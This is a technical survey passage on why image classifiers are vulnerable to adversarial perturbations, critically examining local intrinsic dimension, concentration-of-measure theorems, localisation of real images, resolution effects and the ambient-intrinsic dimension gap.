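Anderberg and colleagues cite evidence that outliers also tend to have high LID, even when nobody has attacked them. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses this tendency to find unfamiliar objects in road scenes by comparing patches of each image with a small reference set of low-LID examples from the known classes. A high estimate therefore suggests that an input is far from the reference data, but not that an attacker perturbed it.

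The model may also explain why small perturbations are hard to see in LID estimates. At a height of one-tenth of the neighbour distance, ID rises by only 1 per cent. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. If the relevant neighbours were 10 away in pixel space, this perturbation would raise ID by at most about 3 per cent.

Deeper in a network, the same perturbation can move the features much further relative to the distances between neighbours. This would explain why Ma and colleagues saw the difference mainly near the output. It would also explain why random noise had so little effect, since attackers choose perturbations to which the network responds strongly. Lorenz and colleagues' results for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are also consistent with this, because the smallest perturbation that changes a label leaves the features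 close to where they started.

If every attack stops as soon as the label changes, the inputs that need the longest perturbations end up highest above the sheet, other things being equal. A large rise in ID for an attacked input would then suggest that the original was hard to attack. This is another reason not to use LID values from attacked inputs as evidence about which clean inputs are vulnerable.

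Perturbation can also lower LID. A point that moves from a 20-dimensional sheet onto a 5-dimensional one belonging to another class then has an LID of 5. The model predicts a rise only for points that leave the data without landing on another part of it.

### Lower dimension in parameter gradients

*GradID* (Razmjoo et al., December 2025) reports a lower intrinsic dimension for adversarial inputs, but in a different space, that of parameter gradients. An image's parameter gradient lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, here in the network's last layer or layers. The paper estimates the intrinsic dimension of a set of these gradients.

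They argue that adversarial images sit in narrow, steep parts of the loss landscape, and that this steepness confines the gradients to fewer directions. In one experiment, they simulated five clients that each sent a batch of gradients to a server. One client used clean images and each of the others used a different attack. On SVHN, the server used the dimension of each batch to identify the attacking clients with over 95 per cent accuracy.

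The way they compute the loss may account for some of the difference. They use the image's true label, even when an attack has made the network answer wrongly. For a final linear layer, the gradient for the weights of class i is

(p_i − y_i)·h

where h is the feature vector, p_i is the probability that the network gives to class i, and y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the network confidently calls a cat a dog, the factor p_i − y_i is close to −1 for "cat", +1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. These factors are nearly the same for every cat that the network confidently calls a dog. For a correctly classified cat they are small remainders that vary from image to image. Gradients from attacked images may therefore have fewer ways to vary simply because the network is confidently wrong about them.

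The choice of neighbours also differs, which can change the result even within one space. Ma and colleagues measured each attacked image against clean ones, while in the client experiment the attacked gradients in a batch were one another's neighbours. If an attack lifts a whole sheet of points to the same height, each point's ID is higher relative to the original sheet but still m relative to the other lifted points. The findings of higher dimension in hidden layers and lower dimension in gradients are therefore compatible.

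Razmjoo and colleagues also tested images individually, by adding each image's gradient to a set of gradients from clean images and checking how the estimated dimension changed. On CIFAR-10, they detected between 92.7 and 100 per cent of adversarial images, depending on the attack. The detector flags any value below the 10th or above the 90th percentile for clean images, so these rates do not show whether the dimension rose or fell. These thresholds should also flag about a fifth of clean images.

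The single-image test also needs the true label, and anyone who had that label could detect a successful attack by comparing it with the network's prediction. Most of the attacks were non-adaptive, meaning the attacker did not try to evade the detector.

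## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

The LID argument predicts that some inputs are easier to attack than others. Several theorems from 2018 support the stronger claim that, when data have enough dimensions, nearly every input lies close to one with a different or wrong label, however the classifier works. These theorems all rely on concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional spaces for nearly all points to lie close to any set of substantial volume.

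### Concentration of measure on a sphere

Suppose someone paints half of a sphere of radius 1 and then adds a strip of width 0.1 along the edge. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the paint now covers 55 per cent of the surface. In 100 dimensions it covers 84 per cent. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give a bound for any number of dimensions n and strip width ε. The unpainted share is at most

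√(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

With ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, this is about one part in seven million.

The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 3,072 coordinates, a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A point's distance from the plane that divides the sphere is the size of a single coordinate, so nearly every point lies within a few hundredths of that plane.

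If the data fill a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 evenly and a classifier labels half of it or less "cat", nearly every point labeled "cat" is within 0.1 of a point with another label, whatever the shape of the "cat" region. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. The result follows from the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, by which any set covering at least half the sphere grows at least as much as a half-sphere when both are widened by the same distance. In high dimension, a half-sphere widened by 0.1 covers nearly the whole sphere.

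### Classifiers that make some errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point is on. They proved that if the classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, z/√n is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.23 for one error in ten million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles this bound.

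A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could move points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors lay on the data manifold, so an attack does not have to leave it to succeed.

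The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can move a point across a boundary halfway between them. A simpler network, which adds up squared quantities, learned an error-free boundary from the same 50 million points, though not from one million. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise the result as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, but Gilmer and colleagues did not prove that.

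Concentration can even make this task easier. Random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and those on the outer sphere about 1.84. So if many training points lie within slightly more than 1.41 of a new point, the new point is on the inner sphere, and this test still works after a small perturbation. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses this to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres.

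Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar limit could explain errors on MNIST. They constructed a region containing 1 per cent of the digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The arrangement of the digits therefore does not prevent a network from being just as accurate and much more robust.

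*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to every distribution with enough concentration. Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of inputs wrong, and that widening any set with at least half of the probability by a distance b leaves out less than 1 per cent. Then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every error would make up at least half of the probability, and widening that set by b would still leave out the 1 per cent that the classifier gets wrong, which contradicts the assumption. Widening the set of inputs within b of an error by another b shows that more than 99 per cent of all inputs lie within 2b of an error.

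For inputs whose coordinates are independent, a known inequality gives the size of the attack. If there are 3,072 coordinates and the classifier errs on 1 per cent of inputs, an attacker who may change 169 coordinates can make it err on at least 99 per cent. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether images are concentrated in the required sense. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes later attempts to estimate how concentrated real data sets are and, from that, the best robustness any classifier could reach on them.

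### Results for every classifier

Mahloujifar and colleagues count a perturbed input as adversarial only if the classifier labels it wrongly. In two other theorems, any change in the classifier's label counts as adversarial, so the theorems also apply to perfect classifiers. However, some of those inputs may really have changed class, as when a perturbation turns a 3 into a real 8.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator produces the images. It takes a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution, called a latent vector, and converts it smoothly into an image. Let L be the generator's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can stretch a small change in the latent vector. If no label covers more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of length η or less is at least

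1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L, this is 83 per cent for any classifier. The bound does not contain d. Dimension matters only when the perturbation is compared with the length of the image vector, which is about √d after rescaling. With L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is 20 per cent of the image's length when d is 100 and 2 per cent when d is 10,000. So in this theorem, too, higher dimension makes the perturbation smaller only relative to the image.

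Fawzi and colleagues tested the bound with a CIFAR-10 generator that has a 100-dimensional latent vector. The bound implies that, for any classifier, a quarter of the images change label under a perturbation of at most 10 per cent of the image's length. In practice, a quarter of the images changed label at 0.2 per cent for an adversarially trained network and at 0.023 per cent for a standard VGG network. The theorem therefore permits classifiers 50 to 400 times as robust as these. Part of this gap may come from the estimate of the generator's smoothness, which Fawzi and colleagues consider too cautious. For perturbations of the latent vector, where the bound does not depend on smoothness, it was only about four to six times the measured values.

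They also show that off-manifold attacks need not succeed with much smaller perturbations than on-manifold ones. A classifier can replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and then label that image. For this classifier, if changing the label takes a perturbation of size r when the result must be a generated image, it takes at least r/2 when any perturbation is allowed.

Shafahi and colleagues assume no generator. Their images are points in a cube with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and each class has a probability density. U is the highest density of a class, so U is 1 for a class that fills the cube evenly and 1,000 for one that evenly fills a thousandth of it. If the classifier gives a class at most half of the cube, the share of its images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

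1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but the proof gives π, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3 per cent. A perturbation of length 1 is small in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, where the diagonal has length 55. It changes a typical colour value by less than five of its 255 steps. More concentrated classes have a larger U, which weakens the guarantee. At ε = 1, the bound falls to 31 per cent when U is 100, and there is no guarantee when U exceeds about 145.

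The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ perturbations. The same formula applies to them, but at the usual radius of 8/255 it gives a negative number even for U = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that radius.

### The dimension in the theorems

The four results make different assumptions about data and classifiers, and not all of them use the same dimension.

| Result | Data | Classifiers | Dimension |
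|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even on each of two spheres | Any that makes errors | Ambient |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Any that makes errors | Ambient in the main examples |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator | Any | Latent |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Limited density in a cube | Any | Ambient |

LID describes how data accumulate around one point, while concentration of measure concerns how the whole distribution spreads out. But the assumptions of these theorems often imply a high LID. If a class has a continuous density in an n-dimensional cube, the share of its images within distance r of a typical one grows like r^n, so LID equals n. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so their LID would be 784, but the measured mean is 6.3.

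In the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, LID would normally equal the latent dimension d if the generator does not flatten any direction. This theorem is therefore the closest of the four to the LID argument. But it also requires the constant L, which bounds how much the generator stretches distances, and LID does not measure this stretching.

If images lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface in the cube, U is infinite and the last theorem gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel so that the images fill some volume, but the density remains enormous. Suppose the noise shifts each of 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255 in either direction, and at least a millionth of the class lies within that range of a single picture. U is then at least (255/16)^3,072 divided by a million, and the theorem's bound is positive only for perturbations longer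 than about 52, which is almost the full diagonal of the cube.

One of their experiments comes closer to separating ambient from intrinsic dimension. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, or 3,136 values, almost the same as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Networks for CIFAR-10 were still far easier to attack than those for the enlarged MNIST, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images, which vary in more ways. That agrees with the LID argument, but the datasets differ in other respects. For example, Yang and colleagues measured MNIST classes as more than three times as far apart as CIFAR-10 classes.

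### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what property data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They call this property "concentration", which is easily confused with concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localisation. A class is localised if nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most C·e^(−nε), for some constant C.

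Their first theorem shows that robustness requires localisation. If a classifier withstands perturbations of length ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, then at least one class must have all but δ of its probability in such a set. Here C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, the same holds for every class with a somewhat larger δ.

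The proof uses the fact that a robust input must be at least ε from the boundary of the region with its label, and in high dimensions very little of a region is that far from its boundary. Reducing a ball's radius from 1 to 0.99 leaves 97 per cent of its volume in three dimensions, but only about four parts in 100 trillion in 3,072 dimensions.

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same tiny set. The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. If each class has all but δ of its probability in a set of its own, and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier is robust to perturbations of length ε on all but δ + γ of inputs. This classifier assigns each class the points within ε of its set and resolves any overlaps.

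The result here depends mainly on the separation between classes, as does Yang and colleagues' theorem about classes at least 2r apart. The formal condition includes no separate limit on volume, because the first theorem implies that separated classes with robust boundaries must be localised.

Pal and colleagues illustrate this on a sphere with n − 1 dimensions. One class surrounds a pole, with distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so its density rises steeply towards the pole. The other class fills the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut between the two classes is a good classifier. A perturbation of length 0.01 can change the label of only a tenth of the first class, and of almost none of the second when n is large, because most of that class is near the equator.

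In this example, LID is n − 1 at almost every point, because the density is smooth everywhere except at the pole, where LID is 1. A classifier can therefore be robust even when LID is high at nearly every input, although small relative moves still reorder the nearest neighbours.

Pal and colleagues claim only that the earlier theorems hold when the data is spread widely enough, not that the theorems are wrong. Their work does not give a general way to find the robust classifier from a limited number of examples.

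### Localisation of real images

In their June 2026 study of image resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether real images are localised. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 categories.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to name which of ten image generators made each one.

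To measure localisation, they drew a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. They then calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

so that e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths. If λ stays the same as resolution rises, the volume falls exponentially with n. In fact λ rose, so the volume fell faster still.

| Collection | 32 pixels a side | 48 | 64 | 96 |
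|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

These are averages over the classes. For VegSeed, the average side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05.

Part of this rise may come from the method. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than n images, so the study used at least 30,000 variants per class, made by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals. That is about ten images per dimension at 32 pixels but barely more than one at 96 pixels, and such a small sample hardly varies in some directions. With independent random data, the shortage of images would add only about 0.4 to λ, compared with the rise of 2.1 for VegSeed. But variants of the same photograph are not independent, so the effect could be larger.

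Even the lowest values are enough to empty the bound of Shafahi and colleagues. A class inside the box has a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere. With γ for the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per colour value, ε² equals nγ. In the most favourable case, the bound then becomes

1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

For large n this is positive only if γ is above about λ/π, which is 0.25 for VegSeed at 32 pixels and 0.93 at 96. An MSE of 0.25 means changing a typical value by half its full range. Even the hardest attacks reported in the study succeeded on 90 per cent of images with an MSE below 0.005.

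Localisation is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but not sufficient. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation between classes generally intractable to measure for real images, so their results do not show that such a classifier exists.

### Attacks at four resolutions

For the attacks, they shrank the images in each collection to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used four networks: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet50, and CLIP+MLP, which attaches a small classifier to CLIP's fixed image encoder. They trained a separate version of each network for each of four conditions: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the inputs, and a denoising step. They trained 192 networks in total across all collections and resolutions.

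For each network, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool it on each correctly classified image, then reported the MSE sufficient to fool it on 90 per cent of those images. As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, this MSE for undefended CLIP+MLP on VegSeed fell from 1.74 millionths to 0.90, 0.37 and finally 0.173 millionths. The most robust network for each collection also became easier to attack by this measure.

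The ℓ2 length of the perturbation changes differently from the MSE, because it equals √(n · MSE) and n rises from 12,288 to 480,000.

| Network and collection | MSE at 64 pixels (millionths) | MSE at 400 pixels (millionths) | Length at 64 | Length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MLP, VegSeed | 1.74 | 0.173 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50, Food-30 | 13.5 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training, Food-30 | 316 | 56.8 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
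| ResNet50, ResynthDB | 6.93 | 0.0526 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

In the first row, the MSE falls tenfold while the length doubles. An attack limited to a fixed average change per pixel is easier at 400 pixels, but one limited to a fixed ℓ2 length is harder. Because n rises 39-fold, the length falls only if the MSE falls by more than a factor of 39. This did not happen for any network on VegSeed or Food-30. On ResynthDB it happened for seven of the 16 combinations of network and defence, all with MobileNet or ResNet50, so these became easier to attack by both measures.

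MSE is probably closer to what a viewer would notice, since the same picture at a higher resolution has a longer vector but looks the same. It also corresponds more closely to relative displacement, because distances between images grow with resolution too. In the first row, the typical change to a colour value falls from about a third of a step to a tenth, on a scale of 255 steps. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving either image in one could remove much of the perturbation.

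Shafahi and colleagues had already worked out how resolution affects the best possible classifier in a simple case. Replacing each pixel of a digit image with a b-by-b block of identical pixels increases the ℓ2 length needed for an attack by exactly a factor of b and leaves the MSE unchanged. The proof uses the fact that a classifier for the enlarged images can average each block and then apply the original classifier. Conversely, a classifier for the original images can enlarge them and then apply the high-resolution classifier. By this standard, higher resolution on its own adds no unavoidable vulnerability.

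Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. They proved that the extra distortion this requires becomes negligible in high dimensions if every label covers at least a fixed share of the cube and U stays limited. Their measurements contradict the second condition. The average targeted attack on Food-30 needed 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

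### An explanation from network design

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues attribute the effect to the networks rather than the data. They point out that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, which should make images easier to classify robustly. They contrast their explanation with the theorems about spheres and cubes and with the result of Amsaleg and colleagues, all of which depend on the data.

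Their argument starts from the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each of the D input values. Before training, engineers usually set a neuron's weights at random with a typical size of 1/√D, so that the neuron's output has about the same spread for any number of inputs. If an attacker shifts every input by a small amount e in the harmful direction, the D effects add up to about

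D · e · (1/√D) = e · √D

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and change the output by only about e. √D is 111 for images 64 pixels a side and 693 for images 400 pixels a side. The example has a single neuron, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for a wide range of deep networks before training, almost regardless of their architecture. In their experiments, this growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised large gradients more strongly.

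If the loss increase needed to change a label stays the same, this gradient argument implies that the typical change per colour value in the resolution study should fall by a factor of 6.25 between 64 and 400 pixels. The MSE should fall by a factor of 39, and the ℓ2 length should stay constant. For the best possible classifier of enlarged digits, the MSE would instead stay constant and the ℓ2 length would grow by a factor of 6.25. The results for VegSeed and Food-30 fall between these two predictions. Some ResynthDB results go beyond the gradient prediction, perhaps because the faint traces that identify an image generator are more visible at high resolution.

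The clearest evidence that adversarial vulnerability is partly due to the networks comes from enlarged images of digits, because enlarging an image adds pixels but no information. Networks with ordinary training became much easier to attack as the images grew, even when the size of the attack was measured by its ℓ2 length. With adversarial training, the ℓ2 length needed for an attack doubled each time the side of the image doubled, as it would for the best possible classifier.

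Results on photographs are harder to interpret, because a larger version of a photograph also contains finer detail. CLIP+MLP also resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it, so its encoder always receives the same number of values. The tenfold fall in MSE on VegSeed must therefore come from something other than that number, such as the finer detail or the finer patterns available to the attacker. The resolution study does not separate the effects of geometry and architecture, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge.

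## Dimension of the data and dimension of the classifier's regions

Raising the resolution of a photograph adds pixel values but hardly any new ways for the picture to vary, so it widens the gap between the ambient dimension D and the intrinsic dimension d. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, trace adversarial examples to this gap, g = D − d. If D stays fixed, a lower d widens the gap, so their theory predicts a more vulnerable classifier, whereas the LID argument predicts a less vulnerable one.

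### On-manifold and off-manifold attacks

An on-manifold attack moves an input along the surface near which the data lie, for instance by redrawing a handwritten 5 until a person would also read it as a 3. An off-manifold attack moves the input off that surface, for instance by slightly altering the background around the 5, and a person still reads a 5. Haldar and colleagues argue that training examples fix a classifier's decision boundary only where there are examples, and that the boundary is an extrapolation everywhere else.

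Suppose all the data lie along a straight line in a plane, and the decision boundary crosses this line at distance 1 from a picture of a cat. If the boundary meets the line at an angle of 10 degrees, an attacker who starts at the picture and moves at right angles to the line reaches the boundary after a distance of only 0.18. If the boundary is perpendicular to the line, moving in that direction never changes the label. The two classifiers agree on the label of every point on the line. LID is the same for both because it depends only on the distances between data points.

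A one-nearest-neighbour classifier reacts differently. If all its stored examples lie on one flat surface and an attacker lifts the input straight off it to a height h, the squared distance to every example grows by h². The order of the neighbours stays the same, and so does the label. Off-manifold attacks of this kind therefore have no effect on the classifier for which Amsaleg and colleagues proved their 2016 result. (If each class has a surface of its own, a move from one surface towards another can still fool it.)

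Both theories can hold because LID describes distances among data points, whereas the gap counts directions in which the data never vary but a trained network may still respond. A higher d can both crowd the neighbours together and leave fewer unused directions.

### The theorem for two-layer networks

Haldar and colleagues model the data as k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d in a d-dimensional space. A linear map places the clusters in D dimensions without changing distances, and each cluster then receives its own random shift, with variance τ² in every coordinate.

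The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the input values and replaces negative results with zero, and its second layer adds up the results. The theorem covers networks whose training has converged. An earlier result of Lyu and Li implies that each first-layer weight vector in such a network is a weighted sum of training examples. The examples contain the cluster shifts, so the weights also point partly in the g directions that carry none of the original signal. On clean data, this part of the weights only adds a constant for each cluster, but an attacker can use it to change the output.

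The theorem says that, with high probability, some off-manifold perturbation flips the label and has an ℓ2 norm of at most the order of

d / (c·√(k·g·τ²))

where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class. The assumptions limit τ² to the order of d/D. If τ² equals d/D, the bound becomes √(d/k)/c multiplied by √(D/g). For d = 100, this last factor is 3.3 when D is 110, 1.41 when D is 200 and 1.03 when D is 2,000. Widening the gap therefore soon stops making a difference to the ℓ2 bound. The corresponding ℓ∞ bound keeps falling towards zero, because a perturbation of roughly constant length spreads over more and more coordinates.

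These are upper bounds on the smallest successful perturbation. They show that an attack of about that size exists, but a falling upper bound does not prove that the smallest attack shrinks. Off-manifold attacks are also not shorter than on-manifold ones in ℓ2 norm. When the gap is wide, Haldar and colleagues find that the on-manifold bound is slightly smaller or about the same.

The conditions are also hard to meet. With two clusters, one condition requires g·τ² to exceed about 2,900. Since τ² is at most of the order of d/D, the intrinsic dimension would probably have to be in the thousands, far above any estimate for CIFAR-10. The simulations are therefore more relevant to real data. Haldar and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 points with d = 100 and searched for the attack size that cut robust accuracy to 10 per cent. As D grew, this size followed the trends in the bounds, and less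 of each unrestricted attack lay along the data.

### Lower intrinsic dimension at fixed ambient dimension

Only one of their experiments tests the prediction that conflicts with the LID argument. They fixed D at 2,000, varied d, and found that networks became more robust as d rose. But the cluster centres have a length of about √d, so higher-dimensional classes are also farther apart. The typical distance between two centres is 6.3 when d is 20 and 20 when d is 200, so an attack of fixed length covers a smaller share of that distance when d is larger.

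If τ² = d/D, dividing the theorem's ℓ2 bound by that distance removes most of the effect. The remaining factor, √(D/g), rises only from 1.005 to 1.054 between d = 20 and d = 200. If τ² = 1/D, the other setting in the simulations, the relative bound grows in proportion to √d because the signal gets stronger while the shifts do not. Greater class separation could therefore explain part of the result.

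For real images, d is so much smaller than D that the conflict between the theories matters little in practice. Haldar and colleagues used three methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension of two image collections.

| Collection | Ambient dimension | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |

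The methods disagree even about which collection has the higher dimension. But for CIFAR-10, the gap is 3,063 if d is 9 and 3,040 if d is 32, a difference of less than 1 per cent, so in practice the gap theory's predictions depend mostly on D.

Haldar and colleagues separated the effect of the ambient dimension D from that of LID by adding grey borders to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises D from 784 to 1,156 but does not change the distances between images, so LID stays the same. As the border grew, smaller ℓ2 perturbations could fool convolutional networks trained on the padded digits, until the effect levelled off. Vulnerability can therefore rise without any change in the LID of the inputs.

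However, the padding test does not confirm the theorem's mechanism. The theorem relies on shifts that differ between clusters, but every image has the same border. A convolutional network also applies the same filters to the border as to the digit, so it may respond to changes in the border for reasons the theorem does not cover.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) offer another explanation, which is that training never adjusts a network's weights in directions where the data do not vary. The weights there keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. Haldar and colleagues reply that the influence of these starting values vanishes once training converges. In their simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay made networks only slightly more robust.

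They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The maximum-likelihood estimate of d rose only from 20.9 to 22.8, and the networks became easier to attack under a fixed ℓ∞ limit. But D rose 25-fold, so the same limit allowed perturbations with five times the ℓ2 length. The gap and D also rise together when d is almost constant, so the experiment cannot show which of them matters.

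### The set of images a network assigns to a class

Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works by closing the gap between the data's intrinsic dimension and the dimension D of the input space, because perturbed examples fill a D-dimensional ball around each original. In this account, robust networks learn from data of higher dimension. Salvatore and colleagues instead measured the dimension of the regions into which a network divides image space, and found it lower in robust networks.

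They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample this set for "cat", they start from an image of noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the probability of "cat", clip any values outside the permitted range, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. A full data set has a million such images.

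Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions,

participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The ratio is D when the variance is the same in all D directions and 1 when all the variance is in one direction. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 in three directions give a ratio of 36/18, or 2. The second measure, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its two closest neighbours and is closely related to LID.

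| Set of CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Region of a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Region of the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The standard network, a WideResNet, classifies 95 per cent of clean images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that its "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, so any picture of a dog lies very close to it. They also argue that earlier theories were based on the wrong dimension, that of the data or of the pixels.

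They compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and reported a "clear negative correlation" between the dimension of the regions and robust accuracy, without giving a coefficient. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the regions of a few classes had participation ratios near 100, and some samples from these regions looked like real deer, dogs or horses. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

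### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point in the cube of possible images. The input is a second random point. Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so the difference between the two points has variance 1/6 in every direction. The D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own directions, the input is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. With R for the root mean square of its radii, this gives

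expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Their example has D = 3,072 and radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, so R is 19.3. The formula gives 509 when d is 20, 470 when d is 250 and 179 when d is 2,000. The squared distance between two random points is 512. At d = 3,072 the formula gives 11, but it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The value for the ellipsoid itself is about 50, which matches the figure Salvatore and colleagues report.

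Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, while an attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74. The model therefore implies that a full-dimensional region is much nearer than a thin one, but not that it is near enough for a standard attack to reach.

In the model, distance depends on size as well as dimension. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions has an expected squared distance of 468, almost the same as that of the 250-dimensional ellipsoid. The participation ratio does not depend on size, so shrinking every sample towards the centre by a factor of ten leaves it unchanged.

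### What the participation ratio measures

The output of an ordinary image classifier varies continuously with its input, so an image with a "cat" probability of 0.95 still has a probability above 0.9 after any small enough change in any direction. The region therefore contains a small D-dimensional neighbourhood of each of its points (cut off only at the edge of the cube). Its true dimension is 3,072 in every such network, including the standard one and the most robust one. The two-nearest-neighbour estimates are consistent with this, because they were still rising at a million samples.

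The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on where the sampling starts. Even without the network, a million images of pure noise have a participation ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063. The 3,060 for the standard network therefore mostly shows that the sampler stopped almost where it began. Consistent with this, the samples' variances cluster around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of uniform noise, and their frequency spectrum is flat, like that of noise.

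The participation ratio can fall even when the samples still vary in most directions. Suppose the sampler keeps the noise and adds large changes along ten directions. If these changes have 30 times the noise's variance in each direction, the ratio falls to about 900. At 100 times the variance, it falls to about 160, although the samples still vary as much as before in the other 3,062 directions.

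This makes the correlation with robust accuracy less surprising. A tiny change to noise is enough to make a fragile network confidently classify it as a cat. For a robust network, the sampler has to change the noise much more, and these larger changes share structure. Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance the sampler travelled rose from near zero for the networks with the highest participation ratios to about 600 for those with the lowest. Robust accuracy, this distance and the participation ratio may all reflect how far an input has to move before the network's output changes much.

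The threshold of 0.9 adds to the effect. Standard networks often give correctly classified photographs a probability of 0.95 or more, but robust ones typically give 0.6 to 0.7. For a robust network, the region leaves out many photographs it classifies correctly, and the sampler has to move further to reach the region.

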